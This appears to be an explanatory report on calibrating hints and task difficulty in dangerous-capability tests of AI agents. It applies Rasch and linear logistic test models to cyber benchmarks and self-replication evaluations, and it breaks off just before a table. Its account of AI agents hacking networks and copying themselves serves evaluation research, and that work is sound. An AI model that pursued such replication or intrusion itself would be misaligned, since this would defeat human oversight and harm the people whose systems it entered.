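# Calibrating Hints and Task Difficulty in Tests of Dangerous AI Capabilities

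## Dangerous capability tests, hints and the logistic model of difficulty

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would make severe harm easier, such as breaking into a company's network or copying itself onto machines it isn't meant to have. AI developers run these tests before they release a system, and government institutes run their own. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes how developers use the results in their safety policies. A developer names in advance the capabilities it would consider intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then tests whether a new system has any of them.

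Evaluators often run one task several times with different amounts of help. They may give the system only the goal, or also tell it which machine has a weakness or what general kind of weakness it is. A success with help is weaker evidence of capability than a success without it, but nobody can tell how much weaker until someone measures how much easier the help made the task. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, is designed for this kind of problem. It estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together from a record of successes and failures, and places both on one scale.

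### What the tests contain

The test-taker here is an agent, meaning a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop of actions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) uses "agent" in the same sense. The same model can do noticeably better or worse in a different scaffold, so a test result applies to the model and scaffold together.

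*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) specifies an agentic task by a description of the goal, a set of starter files, and an evaluator, which is a program that checks the agent's answer. The agent works in a loop. The language model reads its memory and writes a response that includes a command, the test environment runs the command and returns the output, and the scaffold adds that output to the memory. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. The score is 1 or 0. *Cybench* takes its 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which players exploit a security weakness to find a hidden string, the flag. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest.

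Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade, since a program only has to compare two strings, but they leave out much of what a real attack involves. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what they usually lack: operating systems other than Linux, networks in which some machines cannot see others, false leads, and monitoring by defenders. These gaps prompted the move to cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into long chains of attack steps. AISI's earlier ranges still had no active defenders. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off, while the earlier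 GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The purpose of these tests is a little less settled than their format. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds variations on two thresholds in its members' policies. One is whether AI significantly helps people with limited expertise conduct sophisticated attacks, and the other is whether it can carry out a whole attack with no human intervention. OpenAI, for example, counts a model as "Critical" if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". That wording describes unaided work, so a success with hints cannot directly show that a model meets this threshold and can only help estimate how far off an unaided success is.

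"Autonomy" covers long unsupervised work, AI research and self-replication, which evaluators tend to test side by side. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that lists the ability to speed up AI research separately from "long-range autonomy", which means taking a long sequence of actions toward a severe harm without human direction. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, has figures for two of the three. On software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. On simplified self-replication tasks, it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

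Self-replication requires several distinct abilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates propensity (whether a system tries to replicate) from capability (whether it would succeed if it tried), then splits the capability into hacking and copying. A replication test is therefore partly a cyber test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) breaks the process into smaller subtasks and pools their success rates into one estimate. Such pooling needs care, because an agent that completes each of five steps 80% of the time, independently, completes the whole chain only 33% of the time (an illustrative calculation). The steps also differ in difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces AISI results in which two models from 2024 and 2025 did well at obtaining computing resources but had much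 more uneven results on other replication tasks.

### Why evaluators give hints, and what kinds of help there are

One reason to give hints is that a task no agent solves yields almost no information. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents one attempt at each Cybench task, the best agent failed 33 of the 40. Without guidance, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Those failures don't show whether an agent was one step short of a solution or never understood the task. Breaking the tasks into intermediate questions revealed larger differences between agents. The agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of whole tasks but answered 46.8% of the intermediate questions, while the one built on Llama 3 70B solved 5% and answered 8.2%.

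Hints also help evaluators find the step at which an agent gets stuck. Evaluators can look for this step in the logs, and Ghanem describes both predetermined checkpoints and automatic graders that summarise where the bottlenecks are. With a hint, they can test a suspected bottleneck experimentally. If the success rate jumps once the agent has one particular piece of information, finding that piece was probably the obstacle, though the hint may only have saved steps that the agent then spent elsewhere. This matters to developers because their assessments often look for specific bottlenecks. The Frontier Model Forum names attack planning and the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities among the abilities worth checking one by one.

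Some real attackers start with knowledge or access, such as former employees or people who have bought a stolen password. A test that makes the agent discover everything from nothing would understate the danger they pose. AISI starts its cyber ranges after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, which gives the agent a head start even when the evaluator adds no hint. "Unaided" is therefore a relative term, meaning that the agent has only the information in the least informative version of the task. A head start can also be accidental, as in the Zero Energy runs, where a setup error gave the agents extra starting access.

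Evaluators can help an agent in different ways, which are not interchangeable for measurement. The simplest is to give information at the start. The evaluator fixes a text in advance and adds it to the task description for every agent and every run. A set of such texts, each giving more help than the last, makes a series of hint levels. Adding a fixed text creates a second, well-defined task that is easier than the first, so hints at the start suit statistical treatment best.

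Subtask guidance changes more. In Cybench's guided mode, the agent receives a sequence of questions, the last of which is the original task. It has one chance to answer each question and keeps its memory from one to the next. The questions indicate roughly where to look, but they also give the agent a plan, and the budget is different: 5 steps per question, compared with 15 for the whole task in unguided mode. Perhaps unsurprisingly, guidance did not always raise scores. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%, though with 40 tasks these are differences of only two tasks and one task.

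Help given during a run is the hardest kind to specify. Ghanem describes sessions in which a human expert steers the agent between tool calls. The expert's guidance depends on what the agent has just done and on the expert's own judgement, so no two agents receive quite the same help. Ghanem calls the result qualitative information about how close the agent is to a solution.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows a solution. That is a safe assumption for a capture-the-flag task, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the Zero Energy range has no intentionally planted route to compromise. Evaluators therefore have no answer key from which to write a hint about the next step, though they can still vary what the agent knows about the network or what access it starts with.

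### The Rasch model

The simplest model in IRT is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each agent one number, its ability θ, and each task one number, its difficulty b. The chance that the agent solves the task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so a task's difficulty is defined as the ability at which an agent has a 50% chance of success. The chance follows an S-shaped curve, approaching 100% as θ rises above b and zero as θ falls below it.

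The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is θ − b, measured in logits. An agent whose ability is one logit above a task's difficulty has odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of success.

In an example with invented numbers, an agent with ability θ = 1 faces a task of difficulty b = 2. The difference θ − b is −1, so the formula gives a 27% chance of success. A hint then lowers the difficulty by 1.5 logits, to b = 0.5, which raises the difference to +0.5 and the chance of success to 62%. The hint effect δ is the drop in difficulty, here 1.5 logits.

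The case also shows why a gain in percentage points is a poor measure of a hint's effect. On the same task, the same hint raises a much weaker agent's chance of success (θ = −2) from 2% to 8%, and a strong agent's (θ = 4) from 88% to 97%. These are gains of 6 and 9 points, compared with 35 for the original agent. In all three cases the hint adds 1.5 logits, which multiplies the odds of success by about 4.5. Whether real hints add the same number of logits for every agent has to be tested empirically.

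In the Rasch model every task's curve has the same steepness. The two-parameter model drops that restriction and gives each task a discrimination a, which says how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A task with high discrimination separates agents just below its difficulty from agents just above it, while success on a task with low discrimination depends a good deal on luck or on something other than the ability being measured. If a = 2 in the example above, the hint raises the agent's chance of success from 12% to 73%; if a = 0.5, it raises it only from 38% to 56%. When discrimination varies between tasks, their curves can cross, and which task is harder then depends on the agent. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) mentions a further parameter for guessing. Multiple-choice tests of cyber knowledge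 need this parameter, but tasks that end in a long secret string mostly don't, because the string is too hard to guess.

Krsteski and Meyer fitted the Rasch model to 17 agentic benchmarks with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. In 93.7% of random pairs of one success and one failure from their data, the fitted model gives the success the higher chance. They warn against reading too much into this as support for using one number per agent and one per task. With the same abilities but equal difficulty for every task, the figure is still 71.5%, since strong agents succeed more often whatever the tasks are.

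### Percentages, zero and the size of a logit

An agent's average score depends on the tasks as well as the agent, so it does not estimate what the agent can do, as Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges in one cyber suite, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. It averaged 59% on a separate suite of attack scenarios. Any of these figures could be reported as the headline score. The difficulty labels are not measured difficulties either, since this agent did better on Hard than on Medium.

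Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 14%, 15%, 17% and 0% on the four tiers and 27% on the scenarios. As an illustration, converting both agents' scores to log-odds and subtracting gives the newer agent a lead of about 2.3 logits on Easy, 0.9 on Medium, 1.1 on Hard and 1.4 on the scenarios. (Elite is left out because the log-odds of zero are infinite.) If the Rasch model held and the tasks within each group were equally difficult, each lead would equal the difference between the two agents' abilities, so the four leads would agree apart from chance. They do not agree very well. Possible explanations are the small number of challenges, unequal discrimination, more than one ability, or a wide spread of difficulty within some tiers, which shrinks the apparent lead. Telling these apart requires results for each task rather than averages by tier.

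One drawback of moving from percentages to logits is that the logit scale has no natural zero. Only the difference θ − b enters the formula, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted chance the same. The zero has to be set by convention, and Krsteski and Meyer set it at the average ability of their agents. An agent's θ therefore depends on which other agents are in the data. If stronger agents are added, every older agent's θ falls, even though the older agents haven't changed.

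The unit is also a convention. Doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves every prediction unchanged. This is easy to miss in the Rasch model, which sets every discrimination to 1 and so in effect defines a logit by how sharply success rises with ability in the particular collection of tasks. If one suite contains clean tasks and another contains erratic ones, and an analyst fits each separately, a logit in the first will not be the same size as a logit in the second, so an ability of 1.5 on one will not be comparable to an ability of 1.5 on the other. And since zero is arbitrary, an agent at θ = 2 is not twice as able as an agent at θ = 1.

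A hint effect is a difference between two difficulties, so it does not depend on where the difficulty scale's zero is set. It does depend on the scale's unit, so a 1.5-logit hint effect in one suite may not be the same size as a 1.5-logit effect in another.

Some researchers have tried to build difficulty scales with a real zero. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures the difficulty of sequence puzzles in bits, from the complexity of the rule behind each puzzle, and can do so before any person or machine has solved them. He points out that IRT cannot do this because it estimates difficulty from the results of a population of test-takers. When every agent fails a task, raising b always improves the fit, so there is no finite best estimate. An analyst can get one by assuming in advance that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the estimate then depends mostly on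 that assumption. Hernández-Orallo's method works for puzzles that the examiner builds from a known rule, but it is hard to see how it would extend to breaking into a network. For such tasks, a hinted version that some agents do solve is one of the few ways to get a difficulty estimate.

### What the model assumes

The Rasch model treats ability as one quantity. An agent that is excellent at cryptography but very poor at navigating a network gets a single θ somewhere in between, which predicts its performance badly on both kinds of task. The fitted values also reflect other factors that affect success. Krsteski and Meyer note that θ may absorb the quality of the scaffold and its tools, and that the difficulty b may absorb the strictness of the grading, the familiarity of the task, or whether the task is feasible.

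The logistic model also treats outcomes as independent once ability and difficulty are accounted for. Agent tests can easily violate this assumption. In Cybench's guided mode, the agent carries its memory from one question to the next, so an early mistake can spoil several answers. Repeated runs can violate it more subtly. AISI normally repeats each task 10 times per model. If a model saw a published solution during training, its ten successes are effectively one piece of evidence, and counting them as ten makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Krsteski and Meyer also treat every attempt as independent, but their data average 1.2 attempts per agent and task, so the resulting error should be small.

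The main promise of IRT depends on these assumptions. Truong and colleagues explain that if the assumptions hold, a task's difficulty does not depend on which agents attempted it, and an agent's ability does not depend on which tasks it received. They call this an aspiration that depends on the model being right, and the estimates become biased if the tasks draw on several abilities or one outcome influences another. Zhou and colleagues say more bluntly that in AI evaluation the parameters "strongly depend" on which systems and benchmarks were analyzed. An analyst can correct for the part of that dependence that comes from the scale's arbitrary zero and unit, but the rest is a failure of the model and remains after the correction.

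Two empirical questions then remain. The first is how much a hint helps, measured in logits, and whether it helps weak and strong agents equally. The second is whether test suites from different organisations can share a scale when their tasks differ and they often have few agents in common. If they can, results on a cyber range and a self-replication test could both count toward one estimate of what an agent can do.

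## How hint levels are built and what they do to success rates

In most cyber benchmarks, each hint level includes everything from the level below and adds something new. The rise in success rate from one level to the next gives a rough first estimate of how much the added information helps. The estimate is rough because the added material can change more than what the agent knows.

### What each level adds

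*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. In each task, the agent has to write an input, called a proof of concept, that crashes a program because of one particular flaw. The evaluator runs the input on the versions of the program from before and after the developers fixed the flaw. The agent succeeds if only the older version crashes.

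At level 0, the agent has only the older version's source code. Level 1, the main setting, adds a short description of the flaw, typically its kind, cause and approximate location. Level 2 adds a crash trace, which lists the functions and lines of code that were running when a known solution crashed the program. Level 3 adds the patch (the developers' changes to the code) and the source code of the fixed version.

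Even within this one benchmark, the amount of information at a given level varies from task to task. The median description has 24 words and the longest has 158. The median patch edits 7 lines and the largest edits 3,456. A language model wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix, and when two experts audited 150 of them, 6 lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. An average over all tasks at level 1 therefore combines tasks that have very good hints with a few whose hints are nearly useless.

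In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) borrowed this design but needed two sets of hint levels, because their two tracks require different knowledge. The web track contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Level 0 gives only the application's address, level 1 adds the addresses of the vulnerable pages, and level 2 adds the type of each vulnerability. In the network track, the agent tries to take over as many machines as it can in eight simulated company networks. Level 0 gives it an entry point, level 1 adds a map of the network, and level 2 adds a list of specific weaknesses, such as known vulnerabilities and places where passwords have leaked.

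*ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) numbers its levels the other way, so L3 gives the least information. Its 80 test environments contain flaws that arise from the way several network components interact. At L3, the agent is given the addresses it may contact, its limits and the effect it must produce, but not the name of the protocol. L2 adds the protocol, the mechanism of the flaw and the role of each component. L1 adds step-by-step guidance and any attacker-side groundwork that the task supplies. The target, goal, checker and budget stay the same at all three levels, so any difference in success rates between levels comes from the added material or from chance.

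Because each level of a hint ladder includes everything below it, the ladder doesn't show how much a later hint would help on its own. CyberGym's step from level 2 to level 3, for example, measures how much a patch helps an agent that already has a description and a crash trace. The patch might help far more if the agent had neither, or far less if the agent couldn't find the relevant code without them.

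*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting evaluators supply or withhold each hint independently. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to turn a flaw into unauthorised code execution. The three available hints are a description, a patch and an input that triggers the flaw, which makes eight combinations. The default setting withholds only the patch.

In the published ExploitGym experiments, Wang, Schiller and colleagues varied the security defences and the time limit but not the three pieces of information, so they have not yet measured the effect of any of the three. The best agents, built on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved 157 and 120 tasks within two hours when given the triggering input and the description. When the researchers turned standard defences on and reran the solved tasks, the totals fell to 45 and 21. Some of that fall would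 have happened even without the defences, since an agent won't always solve the same task twice.

Some hints are much coarser. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks range from finding an unknown flaw to exploiting a specified one, depending on how much information the agent gets. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes the results as a grid of agents against tasks and lists three conditions for the detection tasks: no hint, the general class of weakness, and the class plus a title. Only 28% of the grid's cells contain a result, so a simple average for each condition could easily compare different agents on different tasks.

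### Success rates by level

CyberGym's original results by level are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4.1 with the OpenHands scaffold solved 3.5% of tasks at level 0, 9.4% with a description, 13.1% with a crash trace as well, and 17.1% with all the hints. The description alone nearly tripled the success rate, and the full set of hints raised it about fivefold. Memorised solutions don't seem to explain the successes at level 0, because the agent had the same 3.5% success rate (5 of 142) on vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

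ProtoArena tested newer models and found a steeper decline. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 39 of the 80 environments (48.8%) with step-by-step guidance (L1), 28 (35.0%) without the steps (L2), and 10 (12.5%) with only the goal (L3). The agents built on Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max also succeeded less often at each level, falling from 21–30 environments at L1 to 7–9 at L3. Miao and colleagues kept only one outcome for each agent, environment and level, so the consistent decline across all five agents is more convincing than any single figure.

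Even with the procedure spelled out, the best agent failed in more than half of the environments, so for many tasks the obstacle was carrying out a plan rather than finding one. The hints also widened the gap between agents, as Cybench's intermediate questions did. The strongest agent succeeded in only 3 more environments than the weakest at L3, but in 18 more at L1.

AgentCyberRange shows more clearly which information matters because it uses two hint ladders and runs each agent three times. The figures below are average success rates in percent. Liu and colleagues ran the GLM and DeepSeek models in Claude Code, a scaffold made for Anthropic's models, and ran every other model in its own developer's scaffold.

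| Model | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Network, level 0 | Network, level 1 | Network, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
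| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

On the web track, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first hint. Averaged over the six agents, the addresses of the vulnerable pages add about 9 percentage points to the success rate, and the vulnerability types add about 1 more. On the network track, the benefit comes from the second hint. The map lowers the average by about 1 point, and the list of weaknesses then raises it by about 9.

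The researchers' analysis of failures may explain both patterns. In the web applications, agents mostly failed because they never reached the vulnerable page. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. A list of addresses removes the need to search for the page. In the networks, 113 of the 156 machines are decoys, and agents spent many steps on machines with no weakness to exploit. A map shows where the machines are, but a list of weaknesses also shows which ones matter.

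Claude Opus 4.7's network figures deserve some caution because Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which it refused to continue. For the other five agents, the map made almost no difference. Their single-run network scores all match whole numbers out of 41, which suggests there were 41 scored targets. If so, the map changed each of these agents' three-run totals by at most two targets.

ProtoArena's L2 also includes a description of how the components fit together, and success rates there were two to three times as high as at L3. But L2 supplies the mechanism of the flaw too, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. The AgentCyberRange results suggest that the mechanism probably accounted for most of it.

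Hints do not necessarily make runs shorter. GPT-5.5 spent about 28 minutes on each web application, whether it had no hints or both hints. Agents had instructions to keep looking for vulnerabilities until their budget ran out, so an agent that saved time on one vulnerability could spend it on another. Part of a hint's apparent effect on one target may therefore come from time that a hint saved on a different target.

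### When more information goes with a lower score

In quite a few published results, agents appear to do worse with more hints, even though an agent can in principle ignore a hint it doesn't need. On the web track, Kimi-2.6 and Qwen-3.7-Max both did slightly worse on average when they were also told the vulnerability types. In ProtoArena, the agent built on GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 16 denial-of-service environments with step-by-step guidance and in 8 without it. Cybench's subtask guidance shows a similar pattern, with small, mixed effects.

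Chance alone could explain most of these. Agents' results vary a great deal from run to run. GPT-5.5 found 31 different web vulnerabilities in its three runs at level 0, but only 17 of them in more than one run. When Qwen-3.7-Max moved from level 1 to level 2 on the web track, its score on a single attempt fell from 26.4% to 12.7%, its average over three attempts fell from 21.5% to 20.0%, and the share of vulnerabilities it found at least once in three attempts rose from 33.6% to 41.8%. The same hint can therefore look harmful, neutral or helpful, depending on the measure.

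Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, tested descriptions more directly. Their agents work on compiled programs without source code, and in the main setting they have both the vulnerable and the fixed version. On 50 matched tasks, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6, exploited 12 programs without a description of the vulnerability and 10 with one. Kimi Code running Kimi K3 exploited none without the description and one with it, and the number of programs in which it triggered the target flaw rose from 32 to 35.

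A two-task difference is small enough to be luck. As an illustration, if an agent had the same 22% chance on each of 50 tasks, two sets of runs would differ by about three tasks on average from luck alone. The description may also have added little for Codex because the agent could already compare the two versions of the program, which often leads to the same part of the program. On one task, Codex went straight to the relevant part with the description, and without it reached that part only after exploring unrelated ones.

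A hint could still lower an agent's chance of success, because it directs attention to a flaw that may be a poor starting point for an attack. Wijayadi and colleagues found four successful runs in which Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for another one. A less flexible agent might have kept working on the hinted flaw. To show that this happens, an evaluator would need to run the same tasks many times with and without the hint, and the published comparisons are too small for that.

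### What a hint changes besides knowledge

The fixed version of a program is an unusual kind of hint because an agent can run it. On 20 matched tasks, Wijayadi and colleagues gave Codex the vulnerable program either alone or with the fixed one. With both, Codex triggered the flaw in 18 tasks instead of 11 and exploited it in 5 instead of 2. Comparing the two programs helps the agent locate the flaw. The agent can also check its work before submitting by confirming that an input crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. CyberGym's level 3 also supplies the fixed source code, so some of its gain over level 2 might come from this checking.

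The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate experiment, Codex made three attempts at each of 20 tasks. It exploited the program in 11.7% of attempts and succeeded at least once on 25% of tasks. With that much variation, a gain from two tasks to five is weak evidence of how much the patch helps. The evidence that it helps at all is stronger. The researchers read the logs of all 26 successful runs in their main evaluation and concluded that in 17 of them, information from the patch had led the agent directly to the flaw it exploited.

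Hints can also raise a score by showing the agent which successes will count. At CyberGym's level 0, the agent can look for any flaw, but it scores only if its input crashes the older version and leaves the fixed version running. An agent that finds a different but real flaw usually fails this test, because that flaw is still present after the fix. Across all their experiments, Wang, Shi and colleagues counted 759 inputs that crashed the fixed version too. The description at level 1 makes the flaw that earns credit easier to find, and it also tells the agent which flaw that is.

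The AgentCyberRange web track has the same feature. Its checker compares each reported vulnerability with a reference list. At level 0, the agents found valid vulnerabilities that were not on the list, including a previously unknown one in a popular program, and received no credit for them. The level 1 hint lists the vulnerable pages, which steers the agent toward the scored targets and also reveals how many there are. In both suites, then, the level 0 score understates how often an unaided agent finds a real vulnerability, and part of the gap between level 0 and level 1 comes from the scoring rule.

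Agents can depart from the intended target even when they have a detailed hint. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks but used the supplied vulnerability in only 120 of them. Wang, Schiller and colleagues count only those 120 as successes, arguing that a fixed target makes agents easier to compare. That is reasonable for a benchmark about particular vulnerabilities, but it would be a bad way to estimate whether an agent can get into a system at all, because GPT-5.5 also got in on the other 90 tasks, with less help.

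A stricter check can reverse the measured effect of a hint. *PoC-Gym* (2026) reports tests of Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model, with and without traces as extra information. With traces, the number of proofs of concept that passed the automatic check during the run fell from 17 to 13, but the number that also passed a later check that they reached the right place in the code rose from 8 to 9. The traces apparently reduced false successes without doing much for real ones, so the first check alone would suggest that they made the agent worse.

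### Developers' scores and the meaning of "level 1"

AI developers already publish results from tests with hints, though readers may not realise it. Wang, Shi and colleagues note that CyberGym appears in the system cards (the documents that describe a model and its tests at release) for several Claude, Kimi and GLM models. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst observes that the industry mostly still publishes level 1 results, where the agent is given a description of a vulnerability that someone else has already found. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. These scores are far above the 17.9% that led the benchmark's main comparison of models in 2025, but they measure how often systems reproduce known flaws from a description, not how often they would find those flaws unaided.

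Scores this high also make the higher hint levels less useful, because an agent that solves more than 90% of tasks with a description has almost no room to improve when it receives a crash trace or a patch. depthfirst attributes some of the remaining failures to restrictions in the test software, or to inconsistencies between a task's description, its patch and its reference solution. If the audit sample is representative, the 4% of descriptions that lacked a usable location would correspond to about 60 of the 1,507 tasks. For today's strongest agents, comparing level 0 with level 1 is more informative, but this requires developers to publish the level 0 result too.

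Test conditions can differ even between runs at the same level of the same benchmark. The Inspect Evals implementation of *CyberGym*, hosted by AISI, runs level 1 without internet access. In the original experiments, an agent could download a missing tool, and one published example shows an agent doing so. A difference between two level 1 scores may therefore come partly from conditions such as internet access, which the level number does not indicate.

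All of these suites test cyber skills. Some of their hints would carry over to the hacking steps of a self-replication test, but a long research task or an attempt to obtain computing resources would need other kinds of hints. The cyber results don't show how much those other hints would help.

Across suites, the phrase "level 1" has no common meaning at all:

| Suite | What the agent has at level 1 | Position on the ladder |
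|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Source code and a description of the flaw | One step above the least informative of four |
| AgentCyberRange, web | The application's address and the addresses of vulnerable pages | Middle of three |
| AgentCyberRange, network | An entry point and a map of the network | Middle of three |
| ProtoArena | The mechanism, the roles of the components and step-by-step guidance | Most informative of three |

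The two middle rows come from the same benchmark, but level 1 doubled GPT-5.5's success rate on one track and left it almost unchanged on the other. Matching levels by their position would be no better, because the most informative level is a list of weaknesses in one suite and a full procedure in another. To combine results from several suites, an analyst therefore has to record what each hint contained and estimate its effect separately for each suite and track.

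## Treating a hint as a change in task difficulty

To compare a hinted success with an unaided one, an analyst needs a model of how the two versions of a task relate. At one extreme, the analyst treats them as separate tasks, and at the other, the analyst assumes that a hint lowers every task's difficulty by the same number of logits for every agent. Models in between let the hint's effect vary by task or by agent. These are more realistic but need more data, and most published results on hinted cyber tasks come from too few runs to support them.

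| Model | Log-odds of success without the hint | Log-odds of success with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | θ − b | θ − b′ |
| Constant shift | θ − b | θ − b + δ |
| Task-specific shift | θ − b | θ − b + δⱼ, with its own value for each task j |
| Shift that varies with ability | θ − b | θ − b + δ + γθ |
| Changed discrimination | a(θ − b) | a′(θ − b + δ) |

### From separate tasks to one shift

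The separate-tasks model gives the hinted version of a task its own difficulty, b′, so the hint effect on that task is b − b′. Both difficulties are on one scale because the same agents attempt both versions. The model assumes nothing about how hints work, but it needs a lot of data. In ProtoArena, Miao and colleagues recorded 1,200 outcomes, one for each of five agents in 80 environments at three levels of guidance. The model would have to estimate 240 difficulties from five outcomes each. At the level with the least guidance, the agents succeeded only 42 times in total, so at least 38 environments have no successes at that level and therefore no finite difficulty estimate.

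The constant-shift model replaces the 80 separate gaps between two levels with a single number:

logit P(success with the hint) = θ − b + δ

The hint then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor for every agent on every task. An analyst can estimate δ from far fewer runs because every task contributes to the same estimate. Unlike the separate-tasks model, this model can also predict a hinted result on a task that agents have only attempted without the hint.

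With only two hint levels, giving each task its own shift is equivalent to giving its hinted version a separate difficulty, because b − δⱼ can take any value that b′ could. The two models differ once the analyst also assumes that the shifts come from a common distribution, usually a normal curve whose average and spread are estimated from the data. A task with few results then gets an estimated shift near the average, while a task with many results gets one close to what its own data would give.

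Estimating the shift on one task takes many runs. Suppose a hint raises an agent's chance of success on a task from 20% to 60%, an effect of 1.8 logits. With ten attempts with the hint and ten without, the standard error is about 1.0 logit, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from near zero to 4. With 100 attempts each, the standard error is about 0.3.

### Fischer's linear logistic test model

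The constant shift is a simple case of a much older idea. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer described the linear logistic test model (LLTM), an extension of the Rasch model that writes a task's difficulty as a sum:

b = q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + … + c

Each η is the difficulty of one mental operation, each q is the number of times the task requires that operation, and c is a constant that sets the scale's zero. The analyst fixes the q values in advance from a theory of how people solve the tasks, then estimates the η values from the data. In the simplest example in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, a task that requires two operations has a difficulty of η₁ + η₂.

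Besides mental operations, the terms can represent an item's position in the test or its format, as Baghaei and Kubinger point out in *Linear Logistic Test Modeling*. Hohensinn and Kubinger used the LLTM to estimate how response formats shift difficulty. Earlier studies had found that a multiple-choice question with one right option is clearly easier than one that requires choosing two right options out of five, or one that requires a written answer. A list of options is similar to a hint because it gives the test-taker information that the written-answer version doesn't.

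An analyst can treat each task at each hint level as a separate item. The item's difficulty is the task's difficulty without hints, b, minus the effect, δ, of each hint given at that level. At CyberGym's level 2, for example, it would be b − δ(description) − δ(crash trace). This is less strict than Fischer's original model, because each task has its own freely estimated difficulty and only the effects of hints must add together.

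It is still a strong assumption that the effects of hints add up. A description and a patch may both show the agent where a flaw is, so both together may help less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the description alone lowers difficulty by 1.2 logits, the patch alone by 2.0 and the two together by 2.2, an analyst has to add a term of −1.0 to the statistical model for the overlap. The analyst could estimate that term from ExploitGym's independent hints, but not from CyberGym's cumulative levels.

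The LLTM also assumes a single ability, and Zhou and colleagues note that its weights are the same for every test-taker. For hints, this means that a crash trace would have to help every agent equally. Later models relax this. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces the development from Fischer's work to explanatory item response theory, a general framework that De Boeck and Wilson published in 2004 and that can also include features of the test-taker.

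The LLTM's record in human testing is a reason not to assume additivity. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, built number puzzles from five operations, such as noticing that two sequences alternate. Every operation was a statistically significant predictor of difficulty, but a model using the operations alone fitted much worse than a Rasch model with a free difficulty for each puzzle. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, was 14,902 for the operations-only model and 13,321 for the Rasch model (lower is better). Allowing each puzzle to deviate at random from its predicted difficulty lowered the first figure to 13,460, but the standard errors of the operations' effects grew several-fold. An analyst who assumes one hint effect for all tasks probably also risks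 reporting an estimate that looks more precise than it is.

### The published cyber results in logits

ProtoArena's published success counts give a rough estimate of the hint effect for each agent. The table shows the gains in log-odds between levels, calculated from these counts and rounded separately.

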